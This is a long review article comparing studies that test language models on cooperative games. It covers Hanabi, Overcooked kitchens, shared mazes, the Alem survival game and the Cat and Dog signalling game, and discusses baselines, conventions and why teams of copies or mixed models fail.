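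R1's two-player score of 6.0 also looks odd beside its other results from Yao and colleagues, which are 16.0 with three players, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five. They don't state how many games they ran. The other eight models' averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be after five games per team size. R1's 11.3 doesn't fit this pattern but would fit three or four games. If R1 played so few, one or two early losses could have lowered its two-player score considerably.

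The researchers handled faulty answers differently, which might also have contributed. Ramesh and colleagues mention that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they advise repeating the request until the answer is valid. Yao and colleagues allowed up to ten retries after an illegal move and counted the game as lost if those failed.

Both studies let a team that loses its last life keep its points, so this rule doesn't explain the discrepancy. It can still raise a score considerably. The published rules give such a team 0, so keeping 15 points in one game adds 1.5 points to an average over ten games. Models that take risks benefit most. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, typically lost all its lives after about 20 to 25 turns, so it would lose many of its points under the published rules.

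Liang and colleagues' results differ even more. In their five-player games, R1 averaged 7.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 7.1, whereas Ramesh and colleagues found a wide gap between reasoning models and GPT-4.1. Under the rules in Liang and colleagues' prompt, each player gets five cards instead of four, which leaves 25 cards in the deck instead of 30, so it runs out sooner. Such differences make it unsafe to compare Hanabi scores across studies, or even to assume that models will rank the same.

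### Training a small model on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also turned their games into two training datasets. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games with the models' answers, and HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which a language model rated every available move from −1 to 1. They used this data to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model with 4 billion parameters.

Hanabi players cannot see their own cards, but before training, this model reasoned in one opening position as if its partner could, so it treated every possible hint as redundant. It also reasoned as if nobody could play a card on an empty stack. It eventually hinted "3", which was no help. After training on games by o3 and Grok 3 Mini, it hinted "1" in the same position, and its partner played a 1 on the next turn.

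Imitating stronger models in this way raised the average score by only about one point. Reinforcement learning raised it much more. The small model produced 16 answers for each of about 6,000 positions from 160 games, and the training program reinforced the answers that chose moves o3 had rated highly. The average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft, both within about 3 points of o4-mini. The trained model played only five shuffles per team size, and these differed from o4-mini's because the trained model's training data came from the original shuffles.

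The small model trained on single positions that o3 had already rated, so it never played with a partner during this training. It could have improved by learning the rules and which moves o3 rates highly, without getting better at understanding other players. Its test partners were copies with the same training, so they would have had the same preferences among moves. Pairing it with a model that had not learned from o3 would show whether the improvement depends on these shared preferences.

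Some of the improvement carried over to another cooperative task, a group guessing game in which ten copies must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target. The share of games won rose from 61.0% to 73.0% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another. Ramesh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had become better at cooperating in general. But the model also improved by up to 6.4 percentage points on EventQA, a test of questions about events in long texts, which involves no teammates. It may simply have become better at keeping track of what had happened, which would help it use the feedback from earlier guesses. Training a second copy on a one-player game that also requires careful tracking would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include this comparison.

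## Copies working together in kitchens, mazes and a survival game

Some shared tasks, unlike Hanabi, can also be done alone. One agent can cook a soup or find its way through a maze, and its solo score can serve as a baseline for its score with a copy. Researchers have tested teams of copies in a kitchen, a maze and a survival game, and some of these tests allow this comparison better than others.

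### Two cooks making soup

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Researchers use a simplified version in which two cooks make onion soup. To make and deliver a soup, they put three onions in a cooker, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to a delivery area. Each delivery earns 20 points, and the cooks try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. The kitchens differ in where the onions, plates and cookers are and in how much the cooks depend on each other.

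*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on this game as well as Hanabi and two chase games. The final version appeared at a conference in April 2025, but the strongest models it tested, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. A model chose an action, such as picking up an onion from a certain dispenser. A separate program ruled out impossible actions and handled all movement by breaking the chosen action into steps.

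For each kitchen, the table compares GPT-4-turbo with agents trained by the better of two reinforcement learning methods. In the last column, GPT-4-turbo's partner is a program trained to imitate recorded human play, and the score is the average of one game from each starting position.

| Kitchen | Trained agents with their own kind | GPT-4-turbo with a copy | GPT-4-turbo with the human imitation |
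|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 216.9 | 173.3 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | below 260 | 260.0 | 190 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 140.0 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | 169.5 | 180.0 | 100 |
| Counter Circuit | 140.1 | 160.0 | 120 |

Without any training on the game, GPT-4-turbo outscored the trained agents in three kitchens but trailed them by 44 points in Cramped Room and 51 in Coordination Ring, a difference of two to three soups each. Agashe and colleagues still conclude that it matches or beats the trained agents overall.

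They also describe language models as robust to unseen partners. GPT-4-turbo did well compared with other agents when the partner was an imitation of human play. In Forced Coordination it scored 120 and 80 from the two starting positions, while an agent that had trained with an imitation of human play scored 59 and 77. But GPT-4-turbo scored lower with this partner than with its copy in four of the five kitchens, including a drop of 80 points in Forced Coordination. The imitation may be a worse cook than the copy, or it and GPT-4-turbo may have got in each other's way. Solo scores for GPT-4-turbo and the imitation would help to tell these explanations apart, but the baselines for Overcooked are trained pairs.

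### Why a visible kitchen needs little theory of mind

Suppose a cooker holds two onions and one cook is walking towards it with a third. The other cook can see this and tell that the soup will soon need a plate. Both cooks see the same kitchen, so the second doesn't have to work out what its partner believes, and it can infer most of its partner's plan from what the partner is carrying. Fetching a plate is the right move whether the partner is a copy, a person or a simple program. In Hanabi, by contrast, a player has to consider what its partner knows and why the partner gave a particular hint. Agashe and colleagues give this difference as one reason the same models did much worse at Hanabi than the trained agents.

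In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where GPT-4-turbo scored highest, each cook can reach everything it needs for a soup from its own side, so two cooks who ignored each other could still deliver plenty of soups. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the cooks and neither can finish a soup alone, but each can see when the other has put an onion on the counter.

In Collab Capture, a chase game, two agents try to trap an adversary in a group of rooms by opening and closing doors. A simple greedy program succeeded in half of its games, so a model may not need much teamwork to succeed. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every game, whether or not it was prompted to interpret its partner's behaviour before each move, but it took an average of 4.75 turns without the prompt and 3.5 with it.

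In Collab Escape, an agent may have to lure the adversary away so that its partner can repair a generator and open the exit. The greedy program never escaped. GPT-4-turbo escaped in 83% of games with the extra prompt and 50% without it. These percentages are consistent with five and three escapes out of six games, so they are weak evidence that thinking about the partner matters more in this game.

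### 198 questions about partners and plans

Agashe and colleagues also tested the models outside the games. From the four games, they picked 66 positions where they judged that an agent had to think about its partner, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. The first question was about the environment, such as the layout or the number of objects. The second tested theory of mind by asking what the partner intended or needed. The third tested what they call joint planning by asking for the best next action. In one position, a cook is about to add the third onion to a cooker, and its partner has to decide what to do next.

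GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly. Models generally did worse on theory of mind, although GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o still did well. On joint planning, even the best model scored below 40%, and some open models did worse than random guessing.

These results seem inconsistent with GPT-4-turbo's success in Overcooked, since a cook has to choose the next action throughout the game. This is probably because the questions cover unusual positions, while most positions in a game are routine. A team can score many points from routine moves and still handle the few difficult positions badly.

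A model may also answer a joint-planning question wrongly because it chooses an inefficient action, even though it knows what its partner needs. Agashe and colleagues could have tested this by adding similar planning questions without a partner. They did compare question scores with game scores and found that success at Overcooked was more closely associated with understanding the environment than with theory of mind, but they compared only four models.

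### The same maze, alone and with a copy

Davidson and colleagues built their test around a solo baseline. Their mazes are 6×6 grids with walls in about 30% of the cells. They made two copies of each map and hid about half the cells in each, so the two together show the whole maze. Each model tried the mazes in three ways.

| Condition | What each instance sees | What a drop from the row above suggests |
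|---|---|---|
| Alone, full map | The whole maze | |
| Alone, split map | Both incomplete maps | Difficulty combining the maps |
| With a copy | One incomplete map | Difficulty cooperating |

In the last condition, the two instances exchange messages in ordinary language for up to 50 turns. They move one step at a time and have to agree on each move. GPT-4.1 then extracts the route from their conversation, and a program checks it against the maze.

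The score gives partial credit. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the team ends *b* steps from the goal, the team scores (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A team that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and one that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

With the full map, about half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze. Splitting the map clearly lowered the scores of about a third of them, while working with a copy lowered nearly everyone's. Scores with a copy ranged from 0.99 for GPT-5 to below 0.2 for the weakest model, with o3 at 0.88 and GPT-4.1-mini at 0.39. GPT-4.1-mini's score was mostly partial credit, since its pairs reached the goal in only 1% of runs. Scores tended to fall most for distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a larger model's behaviour.

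GPT-4.1-mini can solve the mazes alone, so a large part of the loss must come from working in a pair. Without the solo conditions, the pair's score of 0.39 could be due to the model being bad at mazes. The solo baseline is less useful for a model that struggles by itself. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a study of models that work with people, GPT 5.6 Sol solved all 50 mazes alone and Command R solved about a fifth. If a team with Command R failed, the cause could easily be Command R's maze-solving.

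Copies with the same weights can still misunderstand each other. They may have the same habits on average, but two instances can choose different conventions in the same conversation. In one conversation between two instances of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other used column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch immediately because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), are written the same way in both conventions.

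### The first message

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and found that the result often depended on which model sent the first message. The table shows five models paired with GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.39 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Partner | With its own copy | Partner speaks first to GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
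| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Every pair did better on average when the stronger model opened the conversation, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Each pair has the same two models in either order, so skill at mazes alone can't explain the larger differences.

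The opening messages may explain why. When o3 spoke first, it defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed what to do next. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, it explained only some of the map's symbols. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of first assembling the whole map.

To test this, Davidson and colleagues let o3 write only the opening message, then had a second copy of the weaker model take over from it. That one message substantially raised the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own incomplete map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the solution. When o3 instead joined after two weak models had started badly, it helped less the longer they had talked.

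Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with its own copy. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. It scored 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first, which is higher than the 0.76 Gemini scored with its own copy. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the previous move. At other times they explored the maze separately, which the scoring program couldn't interpret, so the low score partly reflects the scoring method.

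Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini show the opposite pattern. They scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies, but 0.32 or 0.28 with each other, depending on which model spoke first. The differences are small but consistent with each model working better with its own copies.

Identical partners also had about 40% lower odds of any disagreement than comparable mixed pairs. This can save time, but some disagreements are useful. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, and Grok 3 Mini went back over the shared map with it until Gemini corrected its mistake.

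### When the messages carry too little

A team can also lose points because its messages carry too little information, even if both players reason perfectly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show this with a small mathematical example. Alice sees two numbers, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. Each number is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability that "yes" is the correct answer is

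0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability is then 0.45, so the team should answer "no". If the players can only announce the answer they prefer, Alice starts with "yes" because b₁ is +1. Bob puts the probability at 0.55 and also says "yes". If b₂ had been +1, he would have put it at 0.85 and still said "yes". Alice therefore learns nothing about b₂, and the team settles on the wrong answer.

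If Bob says "0.55" instead, Alice can work out that b₂ is −1 and arrive at 0.45. When the players announce only their answers, they choose the less likely answer in a quarter of cases. A low joint score can therefore come from limits on communication, even when the players understand each other.

Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agents write whatever they like, including a full copy of their map. But more information doesn't always help. When Shi and colleagues repeated the maze task with newer models and stricter scoring, GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone with the full map, but almost none when two instances exchanged full messages. The solo baseline used the full map rather than the two incomplete ones, so the drop combines the difficulty of merging the maps with that of cooperating.

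Shi and colleagues then had the models send only a probability for each possible move. For three of the four models, this worked no better than sending a single move. Once a separate program had learned from solved mazes how to correct the probabilities, average success after four rounds of messages at least doubled for every model.

But for GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule worked about as well as the learned correction. Whenever the model favoured going up or left, the rule replaced its answer with an even chance of going down or right. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. So much of the improvement came from using the mazes' layout, which would have helped a single player too. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than the crude rule, so it may have made the messages more useful.

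### Separate points for teamwork

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a much longer test built on Craftax, an existing survival game for AI research. Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) explore nine levels, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight monsters for up to 10,000 steps. They receive written descriptions of their surroundings and can send messages and keep private notes.

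Some jobs require teamwork. In a synchronised job, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a short time. Alem counts points for these jobs separately from the base points for ordinary progress, and gives each as a percentage of the maximum for its category. The table shows results at the hardest setting. The language models played in clone teams, without training on the game.

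| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of all 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

Most models did poorly, though many survived for a long time. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score of the 13 models but tied for tenth in coordination. Its agents traded with each other more often than any other model's, but these frequent cooperative actions didn't result in completed joint jobs.

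Tessera and colleagues conclude that skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at coordination. Base points are not a solo score, though, because the agents earn them as a team and can help each other. Some joint jobs also depend on ordinary progress. For instance, several agents must stand at the same forge to make diamond tools, but they can't attempt this until the team finds diamonds. Still, Gemma 4 26B earned more than twice as many coordination points as GPT-5.4 with half the base points, so slow progress can't fully explain GPT-5.4's low coordination score.

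### What Alem's controls reveal about the failures

Alem has a difficulty setting that makes joint jobs harder to complete without changing the map or the number of joint jobs. At the easiest level, an agent has up to 17 steps to finish a handover, and a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's task 70% of the time. At the hardest level, the limit falls to 6 steps and the success rate to 10%, and more jobs require all three agents.

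The trained agents' total fell from 21.4% to 15.3% between the easiest and hardest levels, but the language models averaged about 6% at every level. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the difficulty level to matter. Stricter deadlines make little difference to a team that seldom completes a handover.

The agents had particular trouble with timing. They generally did better at handovers than at the strictest synchronised jobs, which award points only if the agents act together. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18% of the available points for those jobs, and no other model earned more than 9%.

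The effect of communication is clearer. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score at the hardest level fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its base score rose slightly. Reducing or switching off the models' reasoning lowered both kinds of score, so it seems to have harmed their play in general. Removing the notes hurt Gemini's coordination but made little difference to Gemma's, perhaps because Gemini used its notes to plan future turns and Gemma mostly recorded its current situation.

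A model also has to know that a job requires teamwork. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% for coordination when its prompt explained the joint jobs and marked them during play, but 0.7% when it received only the ordinary Craftax rules. The final score doesn't show whether a model failed to recognise a joint job or failed to carry it out.

The evidence on specialisation is weaker. The difficulty setting changes the specialists' advantage, the deadlines and the number of agents required all at once, so comparing difficulty levels can't isolate the effect of specialisation. Roles seemed to matter in a mixed team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models. The team scored 5.0% for coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three models swapped roles, which made Gemini the miner.

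Both figures are below 11.9%, the average for the three models' clone teams. All six mixed teams in the study scored lower on coordination than the average of their models' clone teams, by 3.3 percentage points overall, although their base scores were usually slightly higher. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may struggle to align their conventions or plans.

Unequal skill could produce the same result. Suppose a job needs two agents to each do their part, and one model does its part 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their clone teams succeed in 81% and 1% of attempts, an average of 41%. A mixed pair succeeds in only 9%, even with no misunderstandings between them.

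### A baseline that keeps the task the same

The maze test best separates failures of cooperation from ordinary failures, because the single player and the pair receive the same maze and the same two incomplete maps. Tessera and colleagues also compared Alem with a single-agent version and found lower performance in the multi-agent game, but adding teammates to Alem also adds roles and joint jobs, which makes it a different game. In Overcooked, two cooks should deliver more soup than one, so a solo baseline would instead measure how much the second cook adds.

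Even in the maze, single players and pairs differ in more than the presence of a teammate. A single player writes out the whole route and can revise it, whereas a pair has to agree on each move and keep track of its position over many messages. Davidson and colleagues think limits on turns or text length are unlikely to explain the gap, but the extra work of tracking position could still explain part of it. A stricter baseline would give one instance both incomplete maps and make it move one step per turn.

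The gap also isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 did almost as well with a copy as alone, even in most of the larger mazes. Its few failures in the 6×6 mazes came from the scoring program misreading its coordinates.

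## Two incompatible signals in the Cat and Dog game

When two copies in the maze misunderstood each other's coordinates, they had up to 50 turns to sort it out. In the Cat and Dog game, one player sends the other a single signal, and they can't discuss what it means. Hu and colleagues designed the game to test off-belief learning, and Hayler and colleagues later gave it to language models. A game lasts at most two moves, so the move that lost the points is much easier to find than in Hanabi.

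### Using the lamp or removing the wall

A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can turn on a lamp on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or bail, which ends the game. Unless Alice has bailed, Bob then guesses the animal or bails. The players share one score.

| What happens | Score |
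|---|---|
| Alice bails | 1 |
| Alice removes the wall (−5) and Bob names the animal he sees (+10) | 5 |
| Alice uses the lamp and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice uses the lamp and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice uses the lamp and Bob bails | 0.5 |

Leaving the lamp off is also a signal. Alice can turn it on for a cat and leave it off for a dog, or do the opposite. Either convention earns 10 points if Bob follows it too and loses 10 if he follows the other. Both are Nash equilibria, and Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that when a game has several such equilibria, the concept gives no guidance on which one to play.

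Suppose Bob always guesses, and p is the probability that he shares Alice's convention. Using the lamp then earns, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This is more than the safe 5 points only if p is above 75%. If Alice has no reason to expect one convention over the other, p is 50% and using the lamp earns 0 points on average, less than the 1 point for bailing.

The threshold rises if Bob sometimes bails. If he bails half the time, Alice needs to be more than 97.5% sure that he shares her convention. Bob needs much less confidence. Once Alice has used the lamp, his only safe alternative is worth 0.5, so guessing is better for him if he is more than 52.5% sure. Alice is therefore better placed than Bob to prevent a wrong guess.

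Hu and colleagues trained ten agents on this game with ordinary self-play. When they paired the agents with each other, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

### The same lamp, read as a cat and as a dog

Hayler and colleagues first tested language models as text agents, which choose one move at a time. Each instance received the rules, its role, what it had seen so far and the legal moves, then wrote out its reasoning before choosing. They also told it in the prompt that the score depended on playing well with separately developed partners.

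Gemini 3 Pro consistently followed the convention that a lit lamp means a cat, both as Alice and as Bob, so it succeeded with its own copy. It did poorly with other models.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, that it could not be sure of getting 10 points, and that removing the wall would guarantee 5. It still turned on the lamp for a cat, reasoning that an action usually corresponds to the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the "natural convention" was for a light to mean a dog, because a light is an active warning. It guessed "dog" without considering whether to bail, and the team lost 10 points.

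Hayler and colleagues later tested a new set of pairings that included Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average score over five games.

| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

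Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it did not signal as Gemini 3 Pro had. For the other models, only one set of results per pair fits the averages and standard errors. In these results, when Alice used the lamp, Bob guessed correctly in 4 of 6 games when he was a copy of her and 5 of 15 when he was a different model. The samples are small, but both success rates are below the 75% that would justify using the lamp.

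### When a model's two roles don't fit

A model can fail even when its teammate is a copy of itself. As Alice, it needs a rule for choosing a signal based on the animal, and as Bob, it needs a rule for identifying the animal from the signal. The two instances work out these rules separately, so the rules may not match.

Hayler and colleagues estimated each model's rules by giving it the same position 100 times. As Alice, Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on whichever animal it saw. As Bob, it guessed "cat" if the lamp was on and "dog" if it was off. Two copies would therefore play as follows:

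| Animal | Alice's signal | Bob's guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | On | Cat | 10 |
| Dog | On | Cat | −10 |

Bob's rule would work with a different Alice, but he learns nothing from this Alice's signal, possibly because Alice sees only one animal per game. Each instance may find it natural for the light to mean the animal it sees, whether dog or cat, and it doesn't have to check what it would have done with the other one.

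Grok 4.1 Fast also nearly always turned on the lamp. It averaged −0.75 points over 100 games with its copy and lost 53 of them. Chance doesn't explain the mismatch well, because Hayler and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to its minimum. Most leading models still varied their answers somewhat, though.

GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points with its copy and lost 9 of 100 games. These figures are consistent with Alice removing the wall in 74 games and using the lamp in the rest, which led to 17 correct guesses and 9 wrong ones. If so, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.1 points when it used the lamp and would have done better by always removing the wall, even though its partner was a copy.

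Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually bailed when they played Bob and saw only the lamp. Their caution seems to depend on working through the problem, because both played much worse when Hayler and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

A model that knows its partner is a copy has a reason to use the lamp. If it always finds the same convention natural, its copy should too, and the two can earn 10 points. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction that began, "You are playing a cooperative game with an identical instance of yourself." The instruction also explained that each instance had a different role.

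The models did worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. The models also became more willing to guess as Bob.

If Alice always turns on the lamp and Bob always guesses, Bob is right half the time, whatever rule he uses. With the wall coming down in 5% of games, GPT-5.2 would average about 0.25 points, compared with the 4.50 it scored without the instruction.

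Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behaved as if they had a consistent idea of the natural convention when they did not. Gemini 3 Pro's success with its own copy shows that some models do have a consistent idea of it, at least in this game. Telling a model that its teammate is a copy helps only if the rules it would follow in each role are already compatible, and the model would need to work through both roles to find out.

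### Red lamps and German dogs

Changing the wording changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice. A German translation of the game made this tendency stronger. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept using signals that gave Bob little or no information.

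Hayler and colleagues take this as evidence that wording influences the models arbitrarily, but some sensitivity could be reasonable. The difference between "on" and "off" might suggest a shared meaning, while red and blue provide fewer clues, so it makes sense to remove the wall more often with the colors. Qwen3-14B's bailing is harder to defend, because Alice gets 1 point for bailing and 5 for removing the wall if Bob names the animal he sees.

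Meaningful labels can also help models cooperate. In Hint-Guess, another game in the study, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a clue. Suppose the partner holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the target is 2B, the hinter can show 3C, because a hinter who meant 1A would have shown 1A. Pairs of different models guessed correctly in every game of the three simpler types and in 92% of games of the hardest type. The cards support one interpretation of the hint over the other, while the lamp in the Cat and Dog game gives much weaker support for either meaning.

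### What the lamp game can't separate

The study's abstract attributes the failures largely to a limited understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs. Hayler and colleagues are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that the Cat and Dog game can't distinguish weak theory of mind from a failure to notice that the players have no shared convention. They think both contribute.

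Gemini's reasoning in the failed game fits neither explanation neatly. Gemini wrote that the choice was arbitrary and success was uncertain, but it used the lamp anyway. Hayler and colleagues also observed a strong reluctance to give up 5 points to remove the wall. A model could take its partner's uncertainty into account and still make a poor decision because it avoids a guaranteed loss of points.

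An evaluator could investigate this by asking Alice, before she moves, how likely Bob is to read the lamp as she intends. If she answers 95%, she has misjudged her partner. If she answers 50% and still uses the lamp, her judgement of Bob is reasonable but her decision is not. Changing the cost of removing the wall would provide another check. If the cost is c, and c is no more than 9 points, Alice should use the lamp only when

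p > 1 − c/20,

assuming that Bob always guesses. At a cost of 1 point, the threshold is 95%, and at 9 points it is 55%. If removing the wall costs more than that, bailing for 1 point is the better alternative, so the threshold stays at 55%. A model that weighs the risk and is 65% sure of Bob, for example, should switch from the wall to the lamp once the cost passes 7 points, while a model that always signals would ignore the change.

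### Stronger models and longer reasoning

More capable models don't consistently play this game better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* also found that capability didn't predict cooperation among eight models in a different task, where the models gave up almost nothing by helping.

GPT-5 mini scored lower with its copy when it reasoned more, averaging 3.23 points at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the model was more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that its partner would follow it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too close together to establish a trend.

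For three newer models, the study gives only how often Alice removed the wall:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 far more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol used the lamp in most cases at every reasoning level. The earlier GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time.

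These percentages don't measure how well the models played. Like Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol might have a consistent convention and do very well with its own copy. Its choices would still be risky with an unfamiliar partner, which is the situation Hayler and colleagues had asked the models to play for.

### Other games with copied partners

Hayler and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 play nine simple games with their own copies, and report high failure rates in seven, ranging from 4% to 53%. They count even 4% as high because they want a rate near zero in games this simple. That 4% is Grok's rate in one game, and represents only two failures out of 50.

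In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players holds one of two cards, and the first player can use their action to signal their card to the second. Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that two opposite conventions both earn 10 points, while a safe action earns 8 without any convention. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok averaged 7.80 points and GPT-5.2 7.88. As in Cat and Dog, both models would have scored slightly more by always playing safe.

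The players do better when they can learn from earlier rounds. Ad-Hoc Conventions is similar to Cat and Dog but lasts ten rounds, with a blue and a red lever instead of the animals and a square and a circle instead of the lamp. Revealing the correct lever every time earns 50 points in total, and perfect signalling earns 100. Grok averaged 95.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. Once a signal has worked, both players can keep using it, so the team doesn't need to start with a convention.

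### Models that write the whole strategy

To create a code agent, a model reads the rules before the game and writes a program for each role. The programs then play without further help from the model. Hayler and colleagues tested five models this way. They warned the models in the prompt that policies often fail when played together because they adopt incompatible conventions.

For code agents, self-play means running the two programs that a model wrote together. Alice's and Bob's programs then follow the same plan, so any convention works. Hayler and colleagues also paired programs that one model had written on separate occasions, and programs by different models. The table gives the average scores in Cat and Dog.

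| Model | Programs written together | Same model, written separately | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The high scores in the first column don't show that all five models had solved the game. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.17 there but lost 7.50 points on average when the two programs came from separate answers. The exact values in the middle column are unreliable because they come from only three pairs of answers per model, but they show that a model can write incompatible strategies on different occasions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote compatible strategies across their own answers but had the lowest scores with other models.

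Many code agents tried to find a shared convention by putting the options in order. Some paired "cat" with "on", treating each as the first option. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order doesn't provide a shared convention for players who read the rules in different languages, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

The models also chose incompatible signals in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Grok followed the order in the prompt, so a square meant blue. Gemini used alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek used the square to mean that the correct lever was the same as in the previous round. Programs written together averaged 96.3 points, but programs by different models averaged 25.5, about half of what they could have scored by revealing the lever every time. A program can adapt between rounds only if its author planned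 for that, whereas a text agent can reconsider after each result.

Code and text agents face different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. Hayler and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and judge that code agents rely on fragile conventions more often than text agents do.

### A written rule against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues propose giving all agents the same short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Like Other-Play, this is a general method that independent designers could agree on in advance. Under the hand-written version, an agent should reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent should check whether an equivalent convention could replace the one it is using, and whether two players in identical positions could swap roles.

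In Cat and Dog, the lamp fails this check because its two meanings are interchangeable. With the definition in the prompt, all 16 combinations of the four text agents in the earlier table scored 5 in every game. Hayler and colleagues also showed the agents examples of good play from three other games. Judging by the averages and standard errors, wrong guesses fell from 12 to 6 in 80 games, which is too small a sample to establish that the examples helped.

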